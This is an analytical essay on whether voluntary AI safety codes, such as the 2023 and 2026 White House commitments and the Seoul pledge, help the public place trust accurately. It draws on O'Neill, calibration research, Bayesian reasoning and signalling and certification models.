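# Do Voluntary AI Codes Produce Calibrated Trust or Only More Trust?

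## Trust, trustworthiness and voluntary codes

A voluntary AI code is a published set of commitments about how a company will build, test or release AI, which companies may legally decline to sign. AI companies have signed several such codes, from the joint commitments they made at the White House in 2023 to the accord that the leaders of six companies signed there with President Trump in September 2026. Promoters of these codes often link them to public trust. At the 2026 signing, Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. An Associated Press report published by NPR, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), described the meeting as an attempt to address Americans' fears about AI.

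If a code does raise confidence, it matters whose confidence rises and in which companies. People who come to rely on a careful company benefit, but those who come to rely on a careless one because it signed the same code are worse off than if they had stayed wary.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is the willingness of a person or the public to rely on a company or system because of how they believe it will behave. Trustworthiness is the degree to which the company or system will actually behave as they need it to. Either can change without the other. If a company secretly cuts its safety testing, it becomes less trustworthy immediately but loses no trust until somebody finds out.

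*Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a review of papers from two AI ethics conferences, notes that researchers sometimes use "trustworthiness" to mean an objective attribute of the trusted party and sometimes to mean other people's perception of that party. Trust can be called a mistake only if trustworthiness is objective. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes actual from perceived trustworthiness, and points out that people form impressions of both humans and machines quickly, from minimal cues, some of them irrelevant. A signature on a voluntary code is another such cue. The paper also distinguishes trust from trusting behaviour, since some people who say they distrust AI moral advice still change their judgements after hearing it. Survey answers about trust are therefore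 weak evidence of what people will do.

In her June 2013 talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill said she would rather have more trust in the trustworthy and less in the untrustworthy: "Intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust is the proper aim." She called simply seeking more trust, the goal in much public discussion, "a stupid aim". Her example of too much trust is the savers who gave their money to Bernard Madoff, the American financier who ran a vast fraud. Too little trust can do as much harm. Her lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?* gives the example of parents who refused the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine because they mistakenly believed it was riskier than the disease.

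O'Neill starts from how people place trust in daily life. Asked whether they trust schoolteachers, most people would sensibly reply "to do what?", and then say that they trust some and not others. O'Neill might trust a particular teacher to teach a class to read but not to drive the school minibus. Opinion polls reduce these judgements to a single attitude towards a type of person or institution, and that attitude may have little to do with evidence. People need to judge whether a particular party is competent, honest and reliable in a particular matter. A company cannot rebuild trust by its own efforts, because other people give it. It can only be trustworthy and supply usable evidence that it is. O'Neill's example is a shop that takes back socks without asking questions. She counts this as very good evidence because the shop has made itself vulnerable to its customers.

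In the lecture, O'Neill lists professional codes among the "systems of accountability" that modern institutions use, alongside performance targets, regulatory supervision and audit. She asks whether any such system makes conduct more trustworthy, and whether it helps people place and refuse trust intelligently. A system can do one without the other, and she thinks some do neither. Helping people judge whom to trust is hard because untrustworthy parties have to hide what they are, so they too can use anything that makes a company look responsible.

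O'Neill is less consistent about whether trust has declined than about what to aim for. In the lecture, she says polls generally report a decline in trust during the decades in which accountability grew, but in the 2013 talk she says she found little evidence of a decline in polls over time. Her argument does not depend on which is right, because it concerns where people place their trust rather than how much they trust.

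The case for simply increasing trust is that society will get the benefits of AI only if people trust it enough to use it. Many writers on AI ethics hold this view. Reinhardt (2022), in *Trust and trustworthiness in AI ethics*, examined roughly 100 guidelines from companies, governments and research bodies and found it in most of those that discuss trust. These guidelines describe trust as something to build or increase, and only a few warn against too much of it. But the benefits depend on systems that work and companies that behave well, so where the public already trusts a bad system, the same reasoning supports less trust.

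### Calibration and resolution

Engineers had arrived at a similar position by studying accidents. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See in *Human Factors*, opens with two of them. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and failed to take manual control even as it crashed the plane, and the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours before the ship ran aground. Lee and See contrast these crews with paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Lee and See's remedy is appropriate trust, which they describe with three terms.

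Calibration is how closely a person's trust matches what the system can do. Overtrust is more trust than the system's trustworthiness warrants, and distrust here means less trust than it warrants. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes better systems from worse ones. It is poor when systems that differ widely in capability receive similar levels of trust. Specificity is the degree to which trust applies to a particular function or moment rather than to the whole system over the long run. A voluntary code can easily produce trust with low specificity, because a company signs once but its conduct changes from year to year.

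Lee and See wrote about operators' trust in machines, and their account applies less well to the public's trust in companies. An operator may watch a controller succeed or fail on every shift and adjust their trust accordingly. Hardly anyone outside an AI company sees its safety testing, so a mistaken level of trust can last much longer.

A code might raise trust in every company, or it might bring trust in each company closer to that company's trustworthiness. In an invented example, four companies, A to D, have trustworthiness scores from 80 down to 20 on a scale of 100. (In practice nobody has such scores, which is much of the difficulty.) Before the code, the public trusts all four about equally. In the first version, the code adds ten points to each company's trust score. In the second, it moves each trust score halfway towards the company's trustworthiness score.

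| Company | Trustworthiness | Trust before the code | Trust after an equal rise | Trust after a move towards trustworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 50 | 60 | 65 |
| B | 60 | 46 | 56 | 53 |
| C | 40 | 46 | 56 | 43 |
| D | 20 | 42 | 52 | 31 |
| **Average trust** | | 46 | 56 | 48 |
| **Average gap** | | 18 | 18 | 9 |

The gap is the absolute difference between trust and trustworthiness. Before the code, the four gaps are 30, 14, 6 and 22, which average 18. After the equal rise, they are 20, 4, 16 and 32, and the average is still 18. After the second kind of change, they are 15, 7, 3 and 11, and the average falls to 9.

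Average trust rises ten points under the first code and two under the second, so a pollster who tracked the average would wrongly prefer the first. Its equal rise removes 20 points of undertrust in A and B but adds 20 points of overtrust in C and D. It also leaves resolution unchanged, because the public trusts A only eight points more than D both before and after the code. Under the second code that difference grows to 34 points, against a true difference of 60.

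The average gap also gives overtrust and undertrust equal weight, which favours the first code. In *Dynamic Calibration of Trust and Trustworthiness in AI-Enabled Systems*, Liebherr, Enkel and colleagues (2024) associate undertrust mainly with missed benefits and extra work, but say overtrust can end in serious harm because people stop supervising a system that needs it. If the stakes at company D are high enough, the equal rise has made matters worse even though the average gap did not change.

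The effect on calibration also depends on the initial level of trust. Suppose the public had begun by trusting all four companies at 10. The average gap would be 40, and an equal rise to 20 would cut it to 30. Calibration would improve even though people still would not know that A was safer than D. A code can thus do some good when the public is generally suspicious, without showing which companies deserve trust. To show that a code is informative, a researcher needs evidence that trust moved differently for different companies, and in the right direction.

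### Product, company and oversight

"Trust in AI" can mean trust in at least three things. A person may trust a product, such as a chatbot's answers about medicines. They may trust the company behind it to test new models properly and disclose what goes wrong. Or they may trust the oversight system of regulators, auditors and courts to catch a company that does neither. Reinhardt found that AI guidelines lump together trust in people, in institutions and in technology. Yet one form of trust can change without the others. Lee and See cite research in which employees' trust in a supervisor depended on perceived ability, integrity and benevolence, while their trust in the organisation depended on whether they found it supportive and just.

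A code mostly addresses trust in the company. The signers promise to run tests, report incidents and set up a board committee. A company could keep every promise and still sell a chatbot that gives wrong answers, or ignore them and sell a good one.

Some philosophers would add that it makes more sense to trust a company than a product. Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* quotes Karen Jones, who holds that only things with wills can be trusted. On her view, people can trust firms and government bodies but can only rely on machinery. The same article describes Katherine Hawley's view that trust differs from reliance because it involves a commitment. Someone who counts on a colleague's habit of bringing too much lunch is only relying on the colleague, and has no complaint if one day there is no extra food. If the colleague had promised to bring some,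 that person could fairly feel betrayed. On this view, a code adds something even before anyone knows whether the company will honour it, because it gives the public grounds for complaint if the company does not.

A newly signed code is limited evidence of trustworthiness. Lee and See divide the grounds of trust into performance (what the trusted party does and has done), process (how it operates) and purpose (why it acts). A new code gives evidence about purpose and, if it is detailed, about process. Evidence about performance comes only later, from whether the company does what it committed to do. Lee and See also report that a mismatch between a manager's stated intentions and actions is particularly damaging to trust, so a company that signs a code and then breaks it may end up less trusted than before it signed, if people notice.

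### The kinds of voluntary AI code

Four kinds of arrangement are called voluntary codes. They differ in who signs, who checks compliance and what consequences a breach has. Given O'Neill's sock shop example, these are the features one would look at.

The best-known voluntary codes are pledges that companies make jointly to governments. Company leaders sign, often beside a head of government, and the text is usually short and general. The 2026 White House accord, formally the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*), is more specific than most about checking, because the signers have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Trump described enforcement more loosely, telling reporters, "They're going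 to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The direct consequences of breaking such a pledge are embarrassment and perhaps a worse relationship with the government concerned. Some pledges are even vaguer about who is responsible for what. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), a joint statement from November 2026, begins from collective responsibility and the premise that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. That may well be true, but it gives outsiders little basis for holding a particular company to account.

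A safety framework is a company's published rules for testing its models and for responding when they reach dangerous capabilities. The company writes the rules, can change them, and normally judges its own compliance, sometimes with outside help. A breach damages the company's reputation if outsiders can detect it, and has further consequences only where a law penalizes breaking or misdescribing the framework.

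When a code is backed by a statute, a company remains free not to sign, but the law imposes duties on it regardless, and signing is one recognised way of showing that it meets them. The main example is the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models. A public regulator checks compliance, and a signatory that falls short of the underlying legal duties risks a fine.

Certification labels are the AI version of the trust mark, a seal or label indicating to the public that a firm or product has met some standard. A company applies to a certifying body, which examines the product or the company's procedures and grants or refuses the mark. The company usually pays for the examination, so the certifier has a commercial reason to please the companies it examines. The penalty for a breach is loss of the mark. How severe that is depends on how closely the certifier monitors the company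 after the first award and on whether buyers care about the mark.

The label "voluntary" covers promises that nobody outside the company checks as well as promises backed by a regulator. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations article *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier's Future* (September 2026) that the AI companies' voluntary commitments are a start, but that real safety will take enforceable standards and independent oversight.

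## Three views of what voluntary codes achieve

The one-page 2026 White House accord states no consequences for a company that ignores it, as The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) pointed out. Supporters and critics mostly agree on this gap, but they disagree about what such a promise can achieve. Some think codes earn trust because companies that sign them come to behave better. Others think codes mainly reassure people while the companies carry on as before. A third group thinks a code can show people which companies deserve trust, but only if outsiders can check compliance and a breach has consequences for the company.

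### Codes earn trust

This view is held mainly by governments and the companies that sign codes. President Biden called the 2023 White House commitments "real" and "concrete". A year later Shannon Kellogg, Amazon's vice-president of public policy, said they had been a foundation for work with policymakers and with governments globally, according to Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*. The 2026 accord also has some support outside the industry. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, called it in many ways a positive step towards a self-regulation standard, though one that leaves questions unanswered. RAND Europe, in research for Microsoft over which it kept editorial control, concluded that codes and labels could help build trust in AI products with a reputation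 for being opaque, but it was listing opportunities and had not measured a rise in trust.

The simplest argument for codes is speed. In September 2026, US House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technological advances and the lack of consensus had made the proposals of an earlier House task force on AI obsolete, according to Duball. A defender of codes can argue that a statute based on those proposals would now be obsolete too, and harder to replace than a code.

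Codes also let companies try a practice before a legislature requires it. People who spoke to Transformer said voluntary commitments show policymakers prototypes of possible policies. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, for example, companies promised to publish safety frameworks focused on severe risks before anyone knew what a good framework looked like. The AI Seoul Summit (2024) text therefore allows companies to change their approach as the science develops, provided they publicly explain the changes and their reasons. Lawmakers can then compare several frameworks in use before they write one into law.

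A code can cross borders more easily than a law. The Seoul pledge had 16 signatories from Europe, Asia, North America and the Middle East, including China's Zhipu AI. Michelle Donelan, then the UK's Technology Secretary, stressed that companies from China and the United Arab Emirates had committed not to develop or deploy models whose risks they could not sufficiently mitigate, according to ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety*. The following January, Carnegie Endowment (2025) described Chinese firms as converging with Western companies on AI promises, although the two governments had so far agreed on little about how to regulate the most powerful models. Getting rivals in both countries to make similar promises is an achievement, but it doesn't show that the companies act on them.

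I think supporters' best argument for voluntary codes is that other people can hold a company to a promise it has published.

In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) are mostly sceptical of codes, but they grant that a code sets out criteria the developer itself accepts as fair for judging its behaviour. A company that has promised to test its models for some danger can no longer reply that the test is unnecessary. The promise reaches employees as well as the public, and employees can see practices that outsiders cannot. This helps only if employees know what their company is working on and can raise concerns safely.

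A company can still sign a code and then do nothing. Signers usually reply that enforcement can come later. Mark Zuckerberg told reporters after the White House meeting that the accord was "a start" and not the only thing the companies would ever do. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The body would decide how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments, set rules for reporting incidents and accredit auditors, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of reporting by the technology news site The Information.

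*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that the companies are modelling this body on FINRA, the private organisation that oversees US brokers, after first seeking federal oversight. FINRA has government authorisation, but the three companies intend to proceed without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. A purely private body would have less power than FINRA over a company that preferred to leave.

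A better reply from defenders is that critics themselves use the codes to hold companies to account. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses AI companies' safety work, complained in 2024 that OpenAI's bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders to report flaws, excluded problems with the company's models. His complaint carried weight because OpenAI had promised the White House to reward such reports. But he also told Transformer that the promise was so vague that a bounty with many exclusions could arguably comply, which limits how far critics can hold the company to it.

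### Codes mainly reassure

"Ethics washing" is the charge that a company uses ethical language to look responsible without becoming more so. The phrase follows "greenwashing", the same charge about environmental claims. In their 2020 report, Brundage and colleagues explain why AI companies attract this charge. The companies' principles do not bind them, it is often unclear what actions the principles require, and outsiders can seldom tell whether a company's conduct matches them. A company can fit this description without lying if it sincerely publishes principles so general that they permit everything it was already doing.

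Critics of the 2026 accord say that signing it required very little of companies. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, Connor Martin objects to its wording. Martin used to negotiate agreements with companies for CFIUS, the US government committee that reviews foreign investments for national security risks. The signers say they "believe" each company "should" adopt the listed controls and audits. Martin writes that any government lawyer would strike both words from a CFIUS agreement because they are unfalsifiable. The companies say "will" only when they promise to meet regularly about standards and best practices. Martin judged only the accord's text, not the signers' separate agreement to hire auditors.

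His deeper objection is that the accord does not change companies' financial incentives. A company will move staff and computing power from improving its models to making them safer only if extra spending on safety pays as well as extra spending on capability. Martin cites Anthropic, which made an operating loss of $8 billion in 2025 on revenue of $4.6 billion, according to its leaked share-offering documents. A company in that position may sincerely want to slow down but be unable to afford it.

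Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital policy group, made a similar complaint about the 2023 commitments. He told Transformer that companies had assembled "the trappings of really responsible AI development" without much follow-through. Even when companies said they had tested a model thoroughly, outsiders did not know what the testers had looked for or found.

The charge that codes delay regulation is harder to prove. Duball calls the accord a stopgap for federal legislation, which President Trump continues to oppose. According to 李, the White House had earlier drafted an order to create a public-private AI regulator, but the plan stalled after Zuckerberg and Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, publicly opposed it. Both men then signed the voluntary accord. This sequence fits the critics' charge but does not show that the accord prevented a law, because the plan had stalled before anyone signed and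 Congress was already at an impasse. Alex Pascal, who heads Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers will reduce the harm. If he is right, a code does damage whenever it makes those measures seem less urgent.

*The Sanction of Authority* (Knowles and Richards, 2021) argues that companies might ignore public distrust of AI because it does not affect their sales. People who dislike a brand of shoe can buy another, but they often do not know when a bank or an employer is using AI on them, and they cannot easily refuse it. The paper concludes that the public cannot assess AI systems one by one, and can sensibly trust them only if a wider system of rules and enforcement visibly works. Patients, for example, read a doctor's white coat as a sign of competence because they know the institution behind it. Such signs lose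 their value if people can interpret them in many ways or if rule-breakers go unpunished. On this account, a signature on an unenforced code gives the public little reason to trust a company, because any company can sign.

A code can also conceal a choice about values. A safety framework has to say how much danger is too much, and the company that writes it usually decides. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) 

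deals with legislation, but the article's argument applies to company rules as well. Judgements about acceptable risk unavoidably involve values, so regulators and others with a legitimate claim to speak for the public should have a part in them. A company might keep every rule in its framework and still run risks that the people exposed to them would never have accepted.

The view that codes mainly reassure people is weakest on whether people are in fact reassured. The 2020 report by Brundage and colleagues cites studies and surveys in which large parts of the public did not trust the leading AI organisations to regulate themselves. Critics can answer that a code may be meant for legislators, investors and business customers, who have more power over a company than the public does. A politician who can point to a signed accord before an election has some protection from the charge of doing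 nothing, whether or not voters believe the companies. That answer is plausible, but it changes the claim to one that codes matter because they relieve pressure on companies, even if public trust hardly changes.

### Codes can inform if someone can check them

People who hold this view accept much of the criticism but think that better codes could meet it. The fullest early statement of the view is the 2020 report by Brundage and colleagues, whose many authors included staff of OpenAI and Google as well as academics. They argue that passengers trust an aircraft manufacturer because of the technologies, norms, laws and institutions that keep flying safe, not because of its publicity about safety. AI companies likewise need to make verifiable claims, meaning statements that are precise enough to be false and that people can support or challenge with evidence.

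The report's examples of claims differ widely in how easily they can be checked. A company might say that it will follow the data-use rules it has specified, or that it will broadly act in line with society's interests. An inspector could compare the first claim with the company's records, but no record would refute the second.

The report recommends assessing claims with a method that engineers already use for nuclear plants and aircraft. It has three parts: the claim, the evidence, and an argument that connects them. Suppose a company claims that it tests every new model for dangerous abilities before release. The evidence might be dated test results. The argument would have to show that the tests covered the model the company released, that the testers tried hard enough to bring out its abilities, and that the results arrived in time to stop the release. A company could have genuine test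 results and still fail on any of these points, and someone who sees only the promise or a published summary of the results cannot tell whether it did.

The report calls for trust in proportion to the available evidence, which is close to how engineers define calibrated trust. It predicts both blind trust and blind rejection where people cannot check claims. It also predicts a race to the bottom, since a developer that cannot verify its rivals' restraint has a reason to cut corners too.

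Six years later, some of the same authors argued for outside auditors. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that published information alone cannot produce well-calibrated trust in the leading AI companies, because many of the relevant details are rightly confidential and take expertise to interpret. Without auditors, they warn, the market is prone to adverse selection. A responsible developer pays for expensive safety work, a less careful one makes similar claims while spending less, and customers cannot tell the difference. An audit would let the responsible developer prove its claims.

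Checking matters less if a failed check has no consequences. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told Transformer in 2024 that the field would eventually need outside assessments "with teeth". The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the White House accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight. Martin would judge the accord by the legal test for CFIUS agreements, which must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. He finds good ideas in the accord, including independent evaluators and oversight by company boards, but says it leaves others to create those conditions.

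A company can join voluntarily and still face legal action if it breaks the rules. The 2020 report gives the example of the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, which requires companies holding patents essential to its standards to license them on fair terms. A company that refuses may face a claim for breach of contract and a competition case.

However, audits could become a more convincing form of reassurance, a danger Brundage and colleagues discuss at length in the 2026 paper. They use the frauds at the energy company Enron and the payments company Wirecard, which auditors failed to prevent, to show what happens when auditors depend on a few large clients for most of their income. They draw a similar lesson from the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where regulators had left too much certification to the manufacturer. Companies can shop for a lenient auditor when audit standards are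 loose, but rigid standards encourage box-ticking.

The paper proposes a non-profit body, with standards that governments approve, that would inspect auditors' work and could withdraw their accreditation. The body would fix the aims of an audit but let the methods change as AI does, and each audit report would state how much assurance it gives. This is a sensible design, but companies might try to influence the new body too, so the paper recommends that many of its board members come from outside both the AI and auditing industries. Miles Brundage, the lead author, now works at AVERI, an organisation that promotes AI auditing.

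Voluntary schemes also have a participation problem. If only careful companies accept audits, they bear the cost while the public remains exposed to the others. The 2026 paper looks to customers, investors and insurers to press the rest to join, but predicts that this pressure will reach its limits and that formal incentives will then be necessary. An advocate of checkable codes can therefore end up close to the position of a critic who wanted a law from the beginning.

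### The questions in dispute

The three views lead to different expectations on five questions of fact. The table gives a finding that would count in favour of each.

| Question | Codes earn trust | Codes mainly reassure | Codes inform if someone checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a signature separate careful firms from careless ones? | Careful firms sign more readily, even with nobody checking | Careless firms sign just as readily, or more so | Careless firms stay away only from codes with checks and penalties |
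| Do people notice the quality of a code? | Detailed, well-kept codes raise trust more than vague ones | Any pledge or seal raises trust by about the same amount | People tell firms apart once they see clear results from a credible checker |
| Do members behave better? | Members improve more than similar non-members, without outside enforcement | Members improve no more than non-members | Members improve mainly where a code has monitoring and sanctions |
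| Have AI companies kept their word? | They kept most promises, including expensive ones | They kept the easy promises and dropped those that got in their way | They kept the promises that outsiders could check more often than the rest |
| Can audits or law repair the weaknesses? | Audits and law add little to what codes already achieve | Companies win over the auditors, or use audits to fend off stricter law | Audits expose bad conduct, and the companies responsible lose trust or money |

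A code can improve companies' conduct without giving people better information about which companies to trust. Suppose a code makes each of the invented companies A to D, whose trustworthiness ran from 80 down to 20, ten points more trustworthy, and public trust in each also rises by ten. The extra trust adds no overtrust because conduct has improved to match it, but people are no better able to tell A from D. Both those who say that codes improve conduct and those who say that a signature does not show which company to rely on would be right.

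Better behavior after signing is also not enough to show that a code worked. Companies may have improved because they expected a law, because a rival's accident frightened them, or because they had already planned to. A researcher needs to compare them with similar companies that did not sign, but these are scarce in AI, where a few companies lead the field and most have signed something. The kind of promise also matters, because publishing a document on time is weaker evidence than delaying a profitable model that failed a test.

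The AI industry's record on audits is too short to settle much. Brundage and colleagues found in a 2026 paper that, as of December 2025, auditing of the kind they propose did not yet exist for the leading AI companies. Most of the evidence on whether outside checks can make a weak code effective therefore has to come from older industries such as finance, aviation and consumer goods.

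## When a signature tells the public something

Signing a voluntary code should raise the public's trust in an AI company only if trustworthy companies are more likely to sign than untrustworthy ones. If both are equally likely to sign, people can't use the signature to tell them apart.

### The test

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this exact. Let t mean that a firm is trustworthy and s that it has signed. P(t) is the probability a person gives to t before hearing about the signature, and P(t | s) is the probability they should give it afterwards:

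P(t | s) = P(t) × P(s | t) / P(s)

Here P(s | t) is the share of trustworthy firms that sign, and P(s) is the share of all firms that sign. The probability rises only if P(s | t) is greater than P(s). But P(s) is a weighted average of the signing rates of trustworthy and untrustworthy firms, and one of two rates can exceed their average only by exceeding the other rate. A signature should therefore raise trust only if

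P(s | t) > P(s | not t)

The same condition can be put in terms of signers and non-signers. P(t), the share of all firms that are trustworthy, is a weighted average of the share among signers and the share among non-signers. If signers are above that average, non-signers must be below it. So the condition holds exactly when

P(t | s) > P(t | not s)

or in words, when signers are more trustworthy than non-signers. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, used this comparison to study seals on websites. (The paper's appendix prints one of the inequalities backwards, but the main text has them right.) He cautions that the choice of comparison group matters. A fair test of an AI code would compare signers with other developers of similar models, and there are very few of those.

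How far trust should move depends on the likelihood ratio, P(s | t) / P(s | not t). The odds after the news equal the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. A 60% chance, for instance, is odds of 1.5 to 1.

In an invented group of 100 firms, 60 are trustworthy. Nobody checks compliance with an open code, and 95% of the trustworthy firms and 90% of the untrustworthy ones sign it. Trustworthy firms are only about 1.06 times as likely to sign, so a signature raises the odds that a firm is trustworthy from 1.5 to about 1.58, and the probability from 60% to 61%. With an audited code, 80% of trustworthy firms and 20% of untrustworthy ones pass. Trustworthy firms are four times as likely to pass, so passing raises the odds to 6 and the probability to 86%. They are a quarter as likely to fail, so failing lowers the probability to 27%.

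| What the public learns | Trustworthy firms | Untrustworthy firms | Share trustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed the open code | 57 | 36 | 61% |
| Declined the open code | 3 | 4 | 43% |
| Passed the audited code | 48 | 8 | 86% |
| Failed the audited code | 12 | 32 | 27% |

If the public responds to the open code by raising its trust in every signer to 80%, it overtrusts them by 19 points. People would expect about 74 of the 93 signers to be trustworthy, when only 57 are. For 80% to be justified, trustworthy firms would have to be about 2.7 times as likely to sign as untrustworthy ones, which means that only 36% of untrustworthy firms could sign, not 90%. Refusing the open code is stronger evidence than signing it, since refusal should lower trust by 17 points, but only seven firms refuse.

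Under either code, if people hold the beliefs in the last column, their average trust across all 100 firms is still 60%, because information alone only moves trust from some firms to others. So if trust in every firm rises after a signing ceremony, information about which firms are better cannot be the whole explanation. The extra trust is a mistake unless people were too suspicious before or the firms have improved.

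Many people start from well below 60%. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Pew survey in which 59% of the US public had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Someone who gives a company a 20% chance of being trustworthy should raise that to 21% if it signs the open code, or to 50% if it passes the audited one. People who disagree about how trustworthy the company is can still agree on how strong the evidence is.

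### What keeps careless firms from signing

The audited code has a high ratio because most untrustworthy firms fail it. Firms may also choose to stay away. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, worked out when they would, using the example of an employer who can see job applicants' education but not their productivity. Some workers produce 1 and others 2, and in the example education does not change what they produce. Reaching education level y requires y in money, time and effort from the less productive workers, but only y/2 from the more productive ones.

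The employer pays 2 to anyone who reaches a required level of education, y*, and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker who reaches it is left with 2 − y*, which is less than 1 if y* is above 1. A more productive worker is left with 2 − y*/2, which is more than 1 if y* is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups, and the employer is right to believe that educated workers are more productive. Everybody gets the education if the requirement is below 1, and nobody does if it is above 2.

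Spence requires that a signal cost the worse type more than the better type, and a high cost for both is not enough. If an AI code had a joining fee of $10 million, the public would still learn very little from a signature, because a careless company would pay the same fee as a careful one for the same benefit.

A code with checks and penalties could meet Spence's condition. A careful company already tests its models and employs people who can answer an auditor's questions. A careless company would have to start doing both or risk being caught. Without the checks, this difference disappears, because the careless company can sign the code and then ignore it.

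Openness can even hurt a careful company more than a careless one. Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that a firm documenting the limits of its systems gives regulators, litigants and competitors a guide to its weaknesses, while a firm that says little does not. A company that never looked for problems also has nothing embarrassing to publish. A promise to "be transparent" may therefore be easiest to keep for the companies that test least, unless the code also specifies the tests.

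Paperwork is getting easier to imitate as well. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026) models people who can use AI to produce the signals others judge them by. A signal separates better from worse senders only if the worse ones would lose at least as much by imitating it as they would gain from being mistaken for the better ones. When AI makes imitation easy enough, everybody may end up sending the same signal. A long, well-written safety framework used to be at least some evidence that a company employed people who had thought about the subject, but it is probably weaker evidence now.

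Spence's model leaves out reputation, which may help voluntary codes. His job applicants enter the market too seldom to build a reputation for honest signals. AI companies are few and sign one code after another, so people may discount a company's next promise, but only if they catch it breaking an earlier one. Spence also separates signals, which the sender can alter, from indices, which are fixed. A company's past conduct is closer to an index because the company can't change it afterward.

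### Promises that cost nothing

Economists call a message "cheap talk" if it costs nothing to send and nobody can verify it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed sender who advises someone else on a decision that affects them both. The sender never reveals exactly what it knows, only a range that contains the truth. The closer the two parties' interests, the more informative the advice can be, and if their interests are far enough apart, the advice conveys nothing.

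Some promises in AI codes should therefore be more believable than others. A company does not want rivals or foreign governments to steal its models, so when it promises to guard them, its interests are close to the public's. It has much less reason to delay a profitable product, so its promise not to release a model that is too dangerous should be less believable. Every company would like the public to believe that promise, and a careless company can make it as easily as a careful one.

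*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models of verifiable disclosure, in which a party can withhold information but cannot lie. Silence is then suspicious, because the best firms publish their results, the next best publish theirs to avoid being grouped with the rest, and so on down. The process can stall if some firms have no results, because a company that found something alarming can keep quiet and pass for one that never ran the test. This is a reason for a code to require tests as well as publication.

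Existing AI pledges look more like cheap talk than verifiable disclosure. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) examined the 2023 White House commitments, the Seoul pledge and the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It found that the companies define the risks, choose the criteria, judge their own compliance and interpret the results, and that they don't have to justify their decisions in any forum.

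When every leading firm signs a code, the public cannot use the signatures to tell which of those firms are more trustworthy, even if each firm sincerely means to keep its commitments. Trustworthy and untrustworthy firms sign at the same rate, 100%, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The Associated Press reported that the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI all signed the 2026 White House accord. Their signatures might help someone choose between one of these six companies and a developer that did not sign, but not between Anthropic and Meta.

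When every company signs an AI code, the public also can't find out whether a company that refused would have been any worse. A company may sign because it fears what people would think if it alone refused, but those beliefs go untested as long as everyone signs. Spence noted a similar problem in hiring, where employers' beliefs about applicants who never appear go uncorrected because employers get no data to contradict them.

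People who understand this will discount every company's claims, including the true ones. Papakonstantinou and colleagues compare the result to George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers won't pay extra for a good used car because they can't tell it from a bad one.

### What a certifier chooses to reveal

An outside certifier could in principle solve the problem by inspecting firms and publishing what it finds, but one that sells its services may earn more by publishing very little. *Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) shows that in a class of markets, a monopoly certifier profits most by revealing only whether quality is above a minimal standard. The certifier can still keep a large share of the gains from trade.

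Pollrich and Strausz (2023), in *On the (Ir)Relevance of Fee Structures in Certification*, trace this to the flat fee. As an invented example, suppose buyers would value three companies' products at 20, 50 and 80 if they knew the truth, and would pay only 20 for a product without a certificate if the other two had one. A certifier that publishes exact scores for a flat fee earns the most by charging 30. The companies at 50 and 80 pay, but the company at 20 has no reason to, so the certifier earns 60. Now suppose the certifier gives all three the same certificate. Buyers expect a certified product to be worth the average, 50, so each company will pay up to 30 to avoid being the only one without a certificate. The certifier earns 90, but buyers can't tell which products are better.

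The company at 80 loses most from the shared certificate. It receives 50 and pays 30, which leaves it with 20, the same as it would have got with no certificate at all. It still pays because of what buyers would assume if it didn't.

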